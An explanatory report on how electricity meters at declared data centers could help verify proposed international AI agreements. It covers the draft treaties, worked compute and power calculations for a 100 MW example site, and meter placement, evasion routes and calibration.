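# Electricity metering of declared data centers in proposed international AI agreements

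## What does it mean to meter a declared data center?

Electricity metering of declared data centers is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Each state would declare the buildings that house its large collections of AI chips, and outside inspectors would attach meters to their power cables. Inspectors would use the readings to help judge whether the chips are off, how much work they could have done, and perhaps what kind of work it was. As far as the published proposals show, no such agreement is in force. The evidence on this kind of metering comes from draft texts, laboratory measurements, simulations and the history of arms control.

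A declared data center, or declared facility, is one that a state has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring. The operator runs the facility, and the verifier, which may be another state or an international body, inspects it. A verification scheme has to work even if the operator is dishonest, so technical papers usually assume an operator who wants to run forbidden work and will adjust the machines to hide it.

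AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. They are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing the parameters. Proposals for restricting AI mostly target training, because it produces more capable models, and many would allow inference on existing models to continue. Verifying such a restriction is difficult because the same data center can do either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a supply of 150 megawatts (MW), usable for training or inference. An inspector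 who counted the chips there would learn what the site was capable of, but very little about whether it was being used for training or inference.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Power, in watts, is the rate of electricity use at a given moment and corresponds to FLOP per second. Energy, in watt-hours, is the total electricity used over a period and corresponds to total FLOP.

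### Why electricity is a candidate

Arithmetic on a chip means switching transistors, and every switch costs a little energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

P = rF + P₀

where P is the power at the meter, F the number of operations per second, r the energy that one operation costs, and P₀ everything that is not computing, such as idle draw and cooling. An operator can disguise a forbidden job in many ways but cannot run it for nothing. If r and P₀ were known constants, a verifier could read the amount of computing straight off the meter. They are not: r in particular varies with the chip, the number format, the data and the voltage, so a reading fits a range of workloads.

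The other advantage of a meter is that it sits on the supply cable, outside the hardware and software that the operator controls. AI chips can already report how busy they are and how much power they draw, but a verifier could trust those reports only if the chips had tamper-resistant circuits and authenticated monitoring firmware, which, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, do not yet exist. Cryptographic proofs that a declared training run took place have a related weakness, because they depend on the operator's cooperation. A meter avoids both problems, and inspectors could fit one to an existing data center without replacing any chips.

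*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and whistleblower programs. In the sensor layer, trusted machines would re-run parts of the operator's declared work to confirm that the declaration is accurate. Power meters and similar instruments would then show whether the declared work accounts for everything the site did. This check requires the declarations as well as the meter readings. The paper also lists modeling power use and tamper-proofing equipment among the problems that still need research.

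### An example site of 100 megawatts

A data center's power draw in megawatts is hard to interpret until it is converted into chips and operations. This report illustrates the conversion with one hypothetical declared data center, which draws 100 MW at full load and contains only Nvidia H100 chips and their supporting equipment. The inputs come from published sources, but the calculations are this report's own.

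The H100 is no longer a new chip, but this section uses it because the most detailed draft agreement defines computing capacity in H100-equivalents. That draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the chip's peak speed.

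An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, but running it also takes power for the rest of the server, the network and cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods note from a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives two multipliers for this extra power. The first, 1.82, covers the other server components, network switches and storage. The second, 1.14, is the average ratio in 2023 of a specialized AI data center's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Multiplying 700 watts by both gives about 1.45 kilowatts (kW), which the example rounds down to 1.4 kW. At 1.4 kW per chip, 100 MW supports about 71,000 chips.

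Chips never run at peak speed for long, because they wait for data and for one another. The example assumes 40% of peak. Scher and colleagues call 50% "realistic but optimistic", so 40% is a moderate choice. The arithmetic is then:

- 100 MW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips
- 71,000 chips × 989 trillion operations a second × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^24 operations ÷ 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second ≈ 35,000 seconds, or a little under ten hours

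Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would use about 980 megawatt-hours of electricity at the example site, or about two fifths of what the site uses in a day at full load.

The 1.4 kW figure could be off by perhaps a third in either direction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 MW, or 1 kW each. Real servers also tend to draw less than their rating. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a server with eight H100s peaked at 8.4 kW against a rated 10.2 kW. The figure could also be too low. Epoch AI estimates that a data center built around the newer GB200 systems needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips at peak operation. Applying that factor to an H100 would give 1.7 kW. The table shows how these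 choices, and a different number format, change the example.

| Assumption for a 100 MW site | Power per chip | Chips | Operations per second at 40% of peak | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example site: H100s, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 9.8 hours |
| Power per chip from Koopmanschap and Barten | 1.0 kW | 100,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7.0 hours |
| Peak overhead from Epoch AI | 1.7 kW | 59,000 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 12 hours |
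| The example site with 8-bit numbers | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 5.7 × 10^19 | 4.9 hours |

The last row matters because an H100 handles 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would count those operations in full. Changing the chip has a similar effect. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of the H100, so 100 MW of GB200s would also reach 10^24 in about five hours. A verifier who knows how much power a data center uses but not which chips it has could easily misjudge its computation by a factor of two, even if nobody is cheating.

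The example site is large for a data center but not exceptional. Meta's building complex is 50% larger and belongs to a planned 1,000 MW cluster. According to Epoch AI, running all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30,000 MW, or 300 times as much power as the example site.

### Four rules and one reading

An agreement could use the same meter to check quite different rules. Four come up in discussions of metering, and a reading that shows whether a data center complies with one may be useless for checking another.

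The simplest rule is that the chips must be off. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the operator must power them down, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep confirming that they stay off. Lights, pumps and security systems will still draw power, so the meter will not read zero, and the verifier has to decide how much of the reading such equipment explains. Chips that are idle rather than off also draw power. Vercellino and colleagues put the draw of an idle H100 at 72.5 watts, which comes to about 5 MW across the example site for the chips alone.

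Applying a limit on a site's power only requires comparing the limit with the meter reading. If the limit is 20 MW and the meter shows 25 MW, the site is over the limit, whatever it was doing. Choosing the limit also requires an estimate of how much computing chips do per watt, since the purpose is presumably to limit computing speed. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit speeds above 10^19 operations a second and another would prohibit speeds above 10^20. Reaching 10^19 would take about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, or 14 MW at the example's rate. An operator who replaced those H100s with GB200s could roughly double the computing speed while staying under 14 MW.

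A compute cap limits the total number of operations in a training run, so the verifier has to take the energy used over a period and convert it into FLOP. At full load the example site performs 10^24 operations every ten hours, whether it is training a forbidden model or answering questions from the public, and a month of entirely lawful inference would exceed that number more than seventy times over. Comparing the site's total with the cap therefore doesn't show whether a forbidden run took place. The verifier has to subtract the work that the operator has declared and shown to be real, and check whether the remainder is large enough to contain such a run. For the example site, a run of 10^24 operations is about 1.4% of a month's computing, so the verified work would have to match the site's total more closely than that to rule one out.

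The fourth rule is a training pause that still allows inference. Total electricity use hardly matters under this rule, because two sites could each average 80 MW for a year while only one of them complied. The difference is in how their power draw varies from moment to moment. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, stop to exchange results, and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the result as a rise and fall in power about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing. A verifier needs at least two readings a second to detect the training pattern, so the monthly total on an electricity bill would be useless here, though it might be adequate for verifying a power-down.

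An agreement can also combine these rules. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a certain size, supervise training between a lower size and that one, and leave inference on existing models unrestricted, so their verifier would look at both totals and patterns.

### Metering a known site and searching for a hidden one

In the literature, "power monitoring" can also mean tracking power consumption to find undeclared capacity, which is easily confused with metering declared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared capacity. They put power consumption monitoring under the third task and measurements beside the chips under the first. Baker and colleagues likewise separate accounting for the use of known data centers from ensuring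 that there are no secret ones.

At a declared data center, the verifier already knows that the electrical load is AI chips and wants to know what they are doing. This is a narrower problem than finding a hidden site, and it allows for much better instruments. Someone searching for a hidden site looks through utility records or satellite images of transmission lines for a heavy, steady load that has no good explanation. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to make sure that no state has secretly converted one into a data center.

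Searching for data centers by their power use also gets harder quickly as the target shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is visible in utility data, but its 10 MW load is hard to tell apart from those of smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, similar to millions of mid-size commercial customers.

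The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW at the example's rate, and a search of electricity records is unlikely to find so small a load. One such group is also not very dangerous, because Scher and colleagues calculate that it would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, even with 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. A hidden site of several thousand chips, or many small groups working together, is a greater worry. A meter at a declared facility would not detect that computing, so an operator could pass every reading there while running chips in an undeclared building.

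## Which proposals would have states declare data centers and accept power measurement?

Two draft treaties would require states to declare their data centers and would allow inspectors to measure the centers' power use. The fuller one, by Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to do so. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two long studies leave the terms of an agreement open and examine how states could verify compliance: the six-layer study by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack, Trager and colleagues of the Oxford Martin AI Governance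 Initiative and other institutions. None of the four proposals relies on metering alone, and they differ considerably in how much they would use it.

### What states would declare

The basic unit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the "covered chip cluster", any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. A set also qualifies if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building, and would draw about 34 kW at the example site's rate of 1.4 kW per chip.

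Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. By the same deadline, it would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections to each other. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until its destruction was certified. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, where their owners could keep using them remotely.

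This register would help a verifier interpret a meter reading because it lists the type of chip, and one site can need twice as much power as another with the same capacity in H100-equivalents. But it does not require entries for the servers' rated power, the cooling equipment or the supply cables, all of which a verifier would need to estimate how much of a reading comes from computing. Negotiators could add these entries in one of the technical annexes that Scher and colleagues leave open.

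Another clause would have states aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers in declared facilities, because a mixed site makes it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. If one meter covered the whole site, an operator could attribute the power used by a forbidden job to the ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues do not insist on separation, though. They accept that AI chips often share buildings with other hardware today, and that moving it could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

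The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the proposal's own timeline for locating chips. Under that timeline, set out in an appendix, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would not reach the smallest covered clusters until the second year. Since a few large facilities house the vast majority of AI chips, meters could cover most of the world's capacity early on, while many small sites would still be missing from the register.

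Baker and colleagues mainly want operators to declare their work rather than their data centers. An operator would declare which models it trained or ran and with what data and code, preferably through technology that keeps the contents secret from inspectors. They limit this to large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. A company with a few dozen chips would have nothing to declare, but the draft treaties would require it to register its cluster.

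Harack and colleagues doubt that a verifier can safely ignore small sites. One of their deliberately pessimistic assumptions is that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, the rules have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. This would require many more meters, each measuring only a fragment of any forbidden run.

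### Which training the rules would restrict

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. States would have to report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, including its code, its data and an estimate of its size. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The draft would also limit post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10^23 operations. This limit would apply to today's models, because any training of a model created before the agreement counts as post-training.

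Scher and colleagues chose these numbers partly for practical reasons, and they describe all of them as guesses that need further study. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. States cannot stop people from running those models, but they could prevent large modifications. The ban starts slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The reporting threshold of 10^22 operations fits the definition of a cluster, because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

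The lower thresholds are very small relative to a large data center. The table applies them to the example 100 MW site, running at full load and 40% of peak speed.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time at the example site | Electricity | Share of a month's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Ban on new training above this size | 9.8 hours | 980 MWh | 1.4% |
| 10^23 operations | Ban on post-training above this size | 1 hour | 98 MWh | 0.14% |
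| 10^22 operations | Report and approval above this size | 6 minutes | 9.8 MWh | 0.014% |

A 1% error in a verifier's estimate of the month's computing could hide seven post-training runs at the limit. Monthly energy totals are therefore a poor way to enforce the two lower thresholds at a site this large. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's reports, and on their own presence and other instruments to catch an operator who failed to report.

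Baker and colleagues proposed their sensor layer for much larger activity. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of peak, which is near the bottom of what they call large-scale, would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, or four times the size at which the draft's ban begins. They think sensors outside the chips suit situations where a relatively small fraction of undeclared computing is not a major concern, and they warn that small-scale use could hide in the sensors' margins of error. A verifier who used their methods to enforce the thresholds of Scher and colleagues would need considerably more precision than the methods were designed to give.

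The required precision could also increase over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft therefore allows the head of the agreement's technical body to change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, after which the change needs political approval. It also restricts research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. The draft restricts chip research partly because a hidden data center would be harder to find if it used less electricity. As a side benefit, verifiers at declared sites could keep using their old reference measurements for longer, because the energy per operation would change less from year to year if chip designs stopped improving.

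Some rules on AI can be checked without a meter. Baker and colleagues point out that checking a cap on how much computing capacity someone may own doesn't require knowing what the chips do, only counting the declared chips and making sure there are no large hidden clusters. A rule that a company must run the model it claims to run requires checking only that work, so the site's total is irrelevant.

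A rule against certain kinds of AI development falls in between. The verifier needs to know how much computing went into development and how much into other uses, but does not have to confirm every detail of the other uses. Workload classification might separate the two using high-level measurements such as power draw. Baker and colleagues think it could be valuable, citing a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, but they class it as a supplement because it is too coarse to distinguish permitted training from prohibited training. Alternatively, chips could be locked into small fixed groups that are impractical for training. The verifier would then need to inspect the connections between the chips more than their power draw.

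### Who would take the readings

The two draft treaties have the same training thresholds and almost the same clause on power. They differ mainly in who would govern the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would be an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China. The council would need consensus for proactive decisions, and either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and choose the verification methods. Both countries would also run their own verification in parallel, and the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both.

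The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would create an international agency instead. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members, and would decide most matters by majority. The agency would carry out verification itself and keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. It would have less control over the runs, because an operator could proceed if the agency did not respond to a report within 30 days, whereas the later draft requires explicit approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

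This difference matters for metering because a detailed record of a data center's power use may reveal something about the work done there. Under the earlier draft, an American operator would give this record to an international agency. Under the later draft, Chinese inspectors might well see it, and American inspectors might see Chinese operators' records. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect the two governments to trust their own verification more than anyone else's, though they acknowledge that it risks leaking sensitive information.

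They would also allow verification to differ from site to site. A sensitive facility, such as one belonging to an intelligence agency, might have more automated instruments and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. A power meter seems well suited there, since it can work without anyone entering the computer halls. But its readings would be hardest to interpret at the sites where inspectors had the least access. Scher and colleagues raise a separate political objection, that parties may see unequal treatment as unfair.

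Baker and colleagues leave the choice of verifier open. An operator may find it easier to trust a third party, which has less reason to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. In principle, these employees could also collect meter readings.

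### How much weight power carries

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues commits states to "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared facilities. A power meter is an obvious instrument for estimating a total, but the article does not require one. It leaves the methods to the technical body and lists six groups of them as possibilities:

- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
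- measurements of power, heat and network activity
- functions built into the chips, including remote shutdown
- the operator's declarations of its work
- re-execution of some of that work

The technical body could use all of these or leave the meters out altogether.

In the notes to Article VII, Scher and colleagues compare power readings with the monitoring of missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed American and Soviet inspectors to weigh and scan vehicles leaving a site but not to go inside. They write that measuring a data center's power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter can likewise give "some clues" about what happens there, but that reasonable assurance would probably take a combination of methods, including cameras, inspectors and mechanisms on the chips. This judgment covers measurements at the perimeter and leaves open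 how much a verifier could learn from meters inside the building, close to the chips.

The draft also includes options that would make power measurements easier to interpret. The technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips with slow connections could serve users but could not practically train a large model. The body could also limit how many operations the chips perform per second, or which number formats they use. The format limit is meant to separate AI from other work, but it would also help with power readings, because a verifier who knew that the faster 8-bit format was unavailable would have one less source of error when estimating the amount of computation.

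Baker and colleagues give power measurement a more definite role. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work was done as claimed, testing whether it complies with the rules, ruling out other large-scale work at known data centers, and ruling out hidden data centers. The sensor layer uses power meters and similar instruments for the third task, which re-executing the declared work cannot accomplish.

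Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier try to account for the use of AI chips, with electricity metering helping to estimate how much the chips were used. They chose chips over electricity, water, data, algorithms and skilled staff as the resource to account for in full, because chips are specialized and have a large physical footprint. Electricity has a large footprint too, but most of it goes to other uses. Large AI data centers do stand out, because they use a lot of power in a small space and often have their own substations, but an operator could weaken that signal by spreading the chips over several places.

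Baker and colleagues are fairly cautious about the sensor layer. They expect off-chip methods to be most useful early in an agreement, before advances in AI make even a small amount of undeclared computing dangerous. States that could intercept and check all data passing between chips might not need power meters, because network taps are a separate layer intended to do the same job.

Harack and colleagues give power less prominence. Their summary treats power infrastructure as something states can observe on their own, for example to get a broad idea of how much a rival is investing in AI. To check what chips compute, they propose two other approaches. One uses the confidential computing features of recent AI chips, which protect data during processing and can prove which code ran. The other adds new verification hardware to the data center's network. Both would produce cryptographic commitments,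 short strings that later prove that the operator has handed over the true data and code. A neutral data center, which the parties build and secure together, would then test the data and code without showing them to either side. Both approaches also require inspecting and monitoring the hardware. A power meter could help with this, but neither approach depends on estimating computation from power.

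They also assess which kinds of agreement states could verify. They find that agreements to pool resources for a common goal are verifiable today, as are agreements to share knowledge or AI chips if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on data center computation, including limits on training, are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years. They answer "maybe" on whether a system to detect and respond to computational emergencies would be verifiable by then.

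This verdict is a problem for the draft treaties, which would apply their training limits long before five years had passed. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with human inspectors, who would have continuing physical access, and keep chips switched off if nobody could verify them. They cite an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy off-chip devices faster, perhaps in as little as several months of focused work. An ordinary electricity meter is among the simplest of these devices, so it could plausibly be in place before the others, when there would be little else to check its readings against.

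| Proposal | What states or operators declare | Who verifies | Rule to verify | Role of power readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; training runs above 10^22 operations | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | Ban on training above 10^24 operations, with lower thresholds for post-training and reporting | One of several optional methods |
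| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; training runs above 10^22 operations | An international agency | The same thresholds | One of several optional methods |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code used in large-scale AI work | A government or a third party | Any measurable rule on models, data and code | Part of one layer out of six |
| Harack and colleagues | Data and code, through cryptographic commitments | Left open | Rules on data center computation, among others | Mainly a sign of a state's investment |

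The proposals agree that a verifier should combine several methods, but this consensus is weaker evidence than it might appear because some of the proposals share authors. Aaron Scher co-wrote both the draft agreement and the Oxford Martin study, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that study and the six-layer one. None of the four proposals has been tried between states.

The emphasis on power readings at declared sites is also fairly recent. In 2024, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, listed energy monitoring as a way to find unauthorized data centers without access to them. Scher and colleagues still include it for that purpose, alongside the measurements in Article VII. They rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no rating for clusters of 1,000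 or fewer. They add that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share it more readily. That might also be true of a monthly total from a declared site, but probably not of a record detailed enough to show what kind of work the chips were doing.

### From first disclosures to metering

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An appendix sets out six stages by which governments might get there, which they present as a hypothetical path and not as a recommendation:

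1. The American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and the two countries begin to track chips and to research verification methods.
2. The two governments set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of major training runs. The reports include the locations and capacities of data centers.
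3. They negotiate the limits on training and test methods of verifying chip use.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time gained to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They put the resulting safeguards into practice.

None of these stages explicitly includes power metering. The exchange of data center capacities in the second stage would give each side a figure to compare with satellite images and utility records, but no right to install equipment. The two countries could first use meters in the third stage, when they test verification methods. Harack and colleagues offer a reason to start such tests early. Work on the equipment that verified Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty began years before the treaty was signed, partly because the equipment had to reveal enough about the missiles without giving away other secrets.

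By late 2026, American and Chinese diplomacy had produced a few elements of the first two stages. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree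 on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither meeting was reported to have produced a declaration of data centers or any metering.

The White House has a separate arrangement with American companies, which signed voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The reported terms do not include power measurement, and the arrangement gives China no way to check what happens in an American data center. An auditor hired by a company and given access to its sites could in principle record their electricity use, but another government would still need a reason to believe the figures.

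## Where would the meters sit, and how could both sides trust them?

A power reading is useful to another government only if that government knows what the meter measured and who could have interfered with it. Electricity passes through several stages between the grid and an AI chip, and a meter at each stage measures the power used by a different mix of equipment. Near the grid, a verifier needs only a few ordinary meters. Readings taken near the chips include less power used by other equipment, but they require thousands of meters, and the operator has more reason to worry about what those meters might reveal.

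### From the grid connection to the chip

Vercellino and colleagues describe the usual electrical equipment of a large site. A medium-voltage line from the utility feeds transformers, which lower the voltage. Switchgear routes the current, and an uninterruptible power supply, in effect a large battery, provides power after a grid failure until the backup generators start. Power distribution units then divide the supply among racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each server, a power supply converts the electricity for the chips.

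Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters could measure a whole site's power draw. But that total would also include cooling, lighting, conversion losses and any ordinary computers in the building. According to Vercellino and colleagues, computing equipment accounts for up to 90% of a site's load, so at least 10 MW of the example site's 100 MW would go to something other than computing equipment.

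The verifier cannot simply subtract those 10 MW. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of covert computing, point out that the operator controls the fans and the machines' idle states, and could cut the power they use to make room for hidden work. If the operator saved 2 MW on cooling in cold weather while the verifier still allowed for the usual amount, the operator could use that power to run about 1,600 H100s. This assumes about 1.27 kW per chip, including the rest of the server and the network but not cooling. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 19 days.

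Meters on the cables that feed the computing halls would miss most of the electricity used for cooling. If each cable carried 2.5 MW, the example site would need about 35 of these meters. A meter on each rack would also let the verifier distinguish AI racks from racks of ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the distribution unit connected to each server, mainly to count chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour). The reading would still include electricity used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans.

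Metering each chip avoids most of this, because the verifier then needs to know only how efficiently the chip uses energy. But physical access is difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurement may require manufacturers to redesign the server so that a small device sits between each chip and its power supply. Some chips are easier to meter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 without changing the server. That H200 was a plug-in card with its own cable, but large training clusters mostly use chips mounted directly on a shared board, with no separate cable to clamp.

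| Position of the meter | Meters at the example site | Other load in the reading | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Cooling, lighting, conversion losses, ordinary computers | Standard electricity meters |
| Cables to the computing halls | About 35, at 2.5 MW each | Ordinary computers, network, storage, some losses | Standard electricity meters |
| Rack | About 2,200, at 32 chips each | Processors, memory, fans and switches in the rack | Meters on distribution units |
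| Server | About 8,900, at eight chips each | Processors, memory and fans in the server | Meters on distribution units |
| Chip | About 71,000 | Very little | Redesigned servers, or clamps where a cable exists |

Few cost figures have been published, and none is for power meters alone. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system built mainly on network taps and expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the example site's chips cost about $2.1 billion, so 1% would be $21 million, or roughly $9,600 per rack and $300 per chip. A rack meter should fit easily within that budget. Redesigning every server for $300 a chip looks much harder, especially since the budget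 would also have to cover installation, guards and any other instruments.

In their study of training detection, Kimpson and colleagues expect retrofitted meters to sit at the rack or the facility input and take around ten readings a second. Rack meters seem better for estimating computation because their readings exclude the building's cooling. A verifier who only wants to confirm that a site is off could use far fewer meters.

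### Generators, batteries and hidden cables

A meter at the grid connection misses any electricity that the site generates itself. Most large data centers have backup generators, and protective switches can move the whole load onto local supplies within seconds. Vercellino and colleagues cite an event in Virginia in 2024, when 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a transmission line fault. A grid-side meter would record such an event as a near-shutdown, even if the chips kept running on backup power.

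The power that the site actually uses is

site load = grid supply + generator output + battery discharge − battery charging

so the verifier needs either a meter on every term or meters placed after all the sources. Generators matter most for the energy total. An unmetered 10 MW generator running for a month would supply 7,200 megawatt-hours, enough for seven training runs of 10^24 operations at the example site. A battery can only return energy that it took in earlier. One that held 10 megawatt-hours could supply about 10^22 operations before the operator had to recharge it, and the recharging would show up on the grid meter.

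Batteries are a bigger problem for a verifier who is looking for the regular power swings of training. Kimpson and colleagues explain that an operator could discharge a battery while the chips compute and recharge it while they exchange results, so that a meter upstream would record a flat load. The battery wouldn't need to hold much energy. If power drops by 30 MW during the exchange, and computing takes up 70% of a one-second cycle, flattening the load requires less than 2 kilowatt-hours of storage, though the electronics would have to handle about 20 MW. The operator would also have to pay for wear and the energy lost in every cycle. Smoothing equipment isn't proof of cheating, because grid operators may want it too.

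Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond by placing a second meter between the energy store and the chips. A meter on the store would also work, since the store has to charge and discharge in rhythm with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, a rack-level meter is too far upstream, and the verifier would have to meter individual servers or the batteries.

None of these arrangements works if a cable bypasses the meters. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may need to check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Harack and colleagues propose a schedule for hardware inspections that would also suit wiring, with one full inspection at the outset and smaller ones when the operator does maintenance or the verifier requests a visit. Physical inspection is one of the few verification methods that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates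 as deployable today. But it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous, so an operator could add a cable between visits. Seals on electrical panels and cameras along the cable routes would have to cover those gaps.

Inspectors can also check meters at two levels against each other. If the rack readings, the cooling and the known losses add up to 94 MW but the site draws 97 MW, inspectors should look for a branch that no rack meter covers. With a 1% error in the totals, however, a hidden branch of 1 MW, or about 800 H100s, could go unnoticed.

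### Calibration and heat

Kimpson and colleagues represent a meter's reading roughly as

reading = g × true power + noise

where g is the calibration factor, equal to 1 for a perfect instrument. Random noise averages out over a long enough period, but an error in g does not. If g were 0.99, a meter at the example site would miss 720 megawatt-hours in a month at full load, or about 70% of the energy for a run of 10^24 operations. Kimpson and colleagues set g to 1 in their training simulations and assume a perfect meter in their study of covert computing, so real calibration errors would come on top of the uncertainties they report.

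Inspectors could measure g by connecting a test load of known power, or by leaving a reference meter on the same cable for a day. They would have to repeat the test from time to time because instruments drift. The operator should take part, since a meter that reads too high could lead to a false accusation. The chips' own power readings are of limited use, even if the operator has not falsified them. Vercellino and colleagues report that Nvidia's readings are accurate to about 5%, so inspectors might be able to use them to detect a meter that was badly wrong, but not to settle a dispute over 1%.

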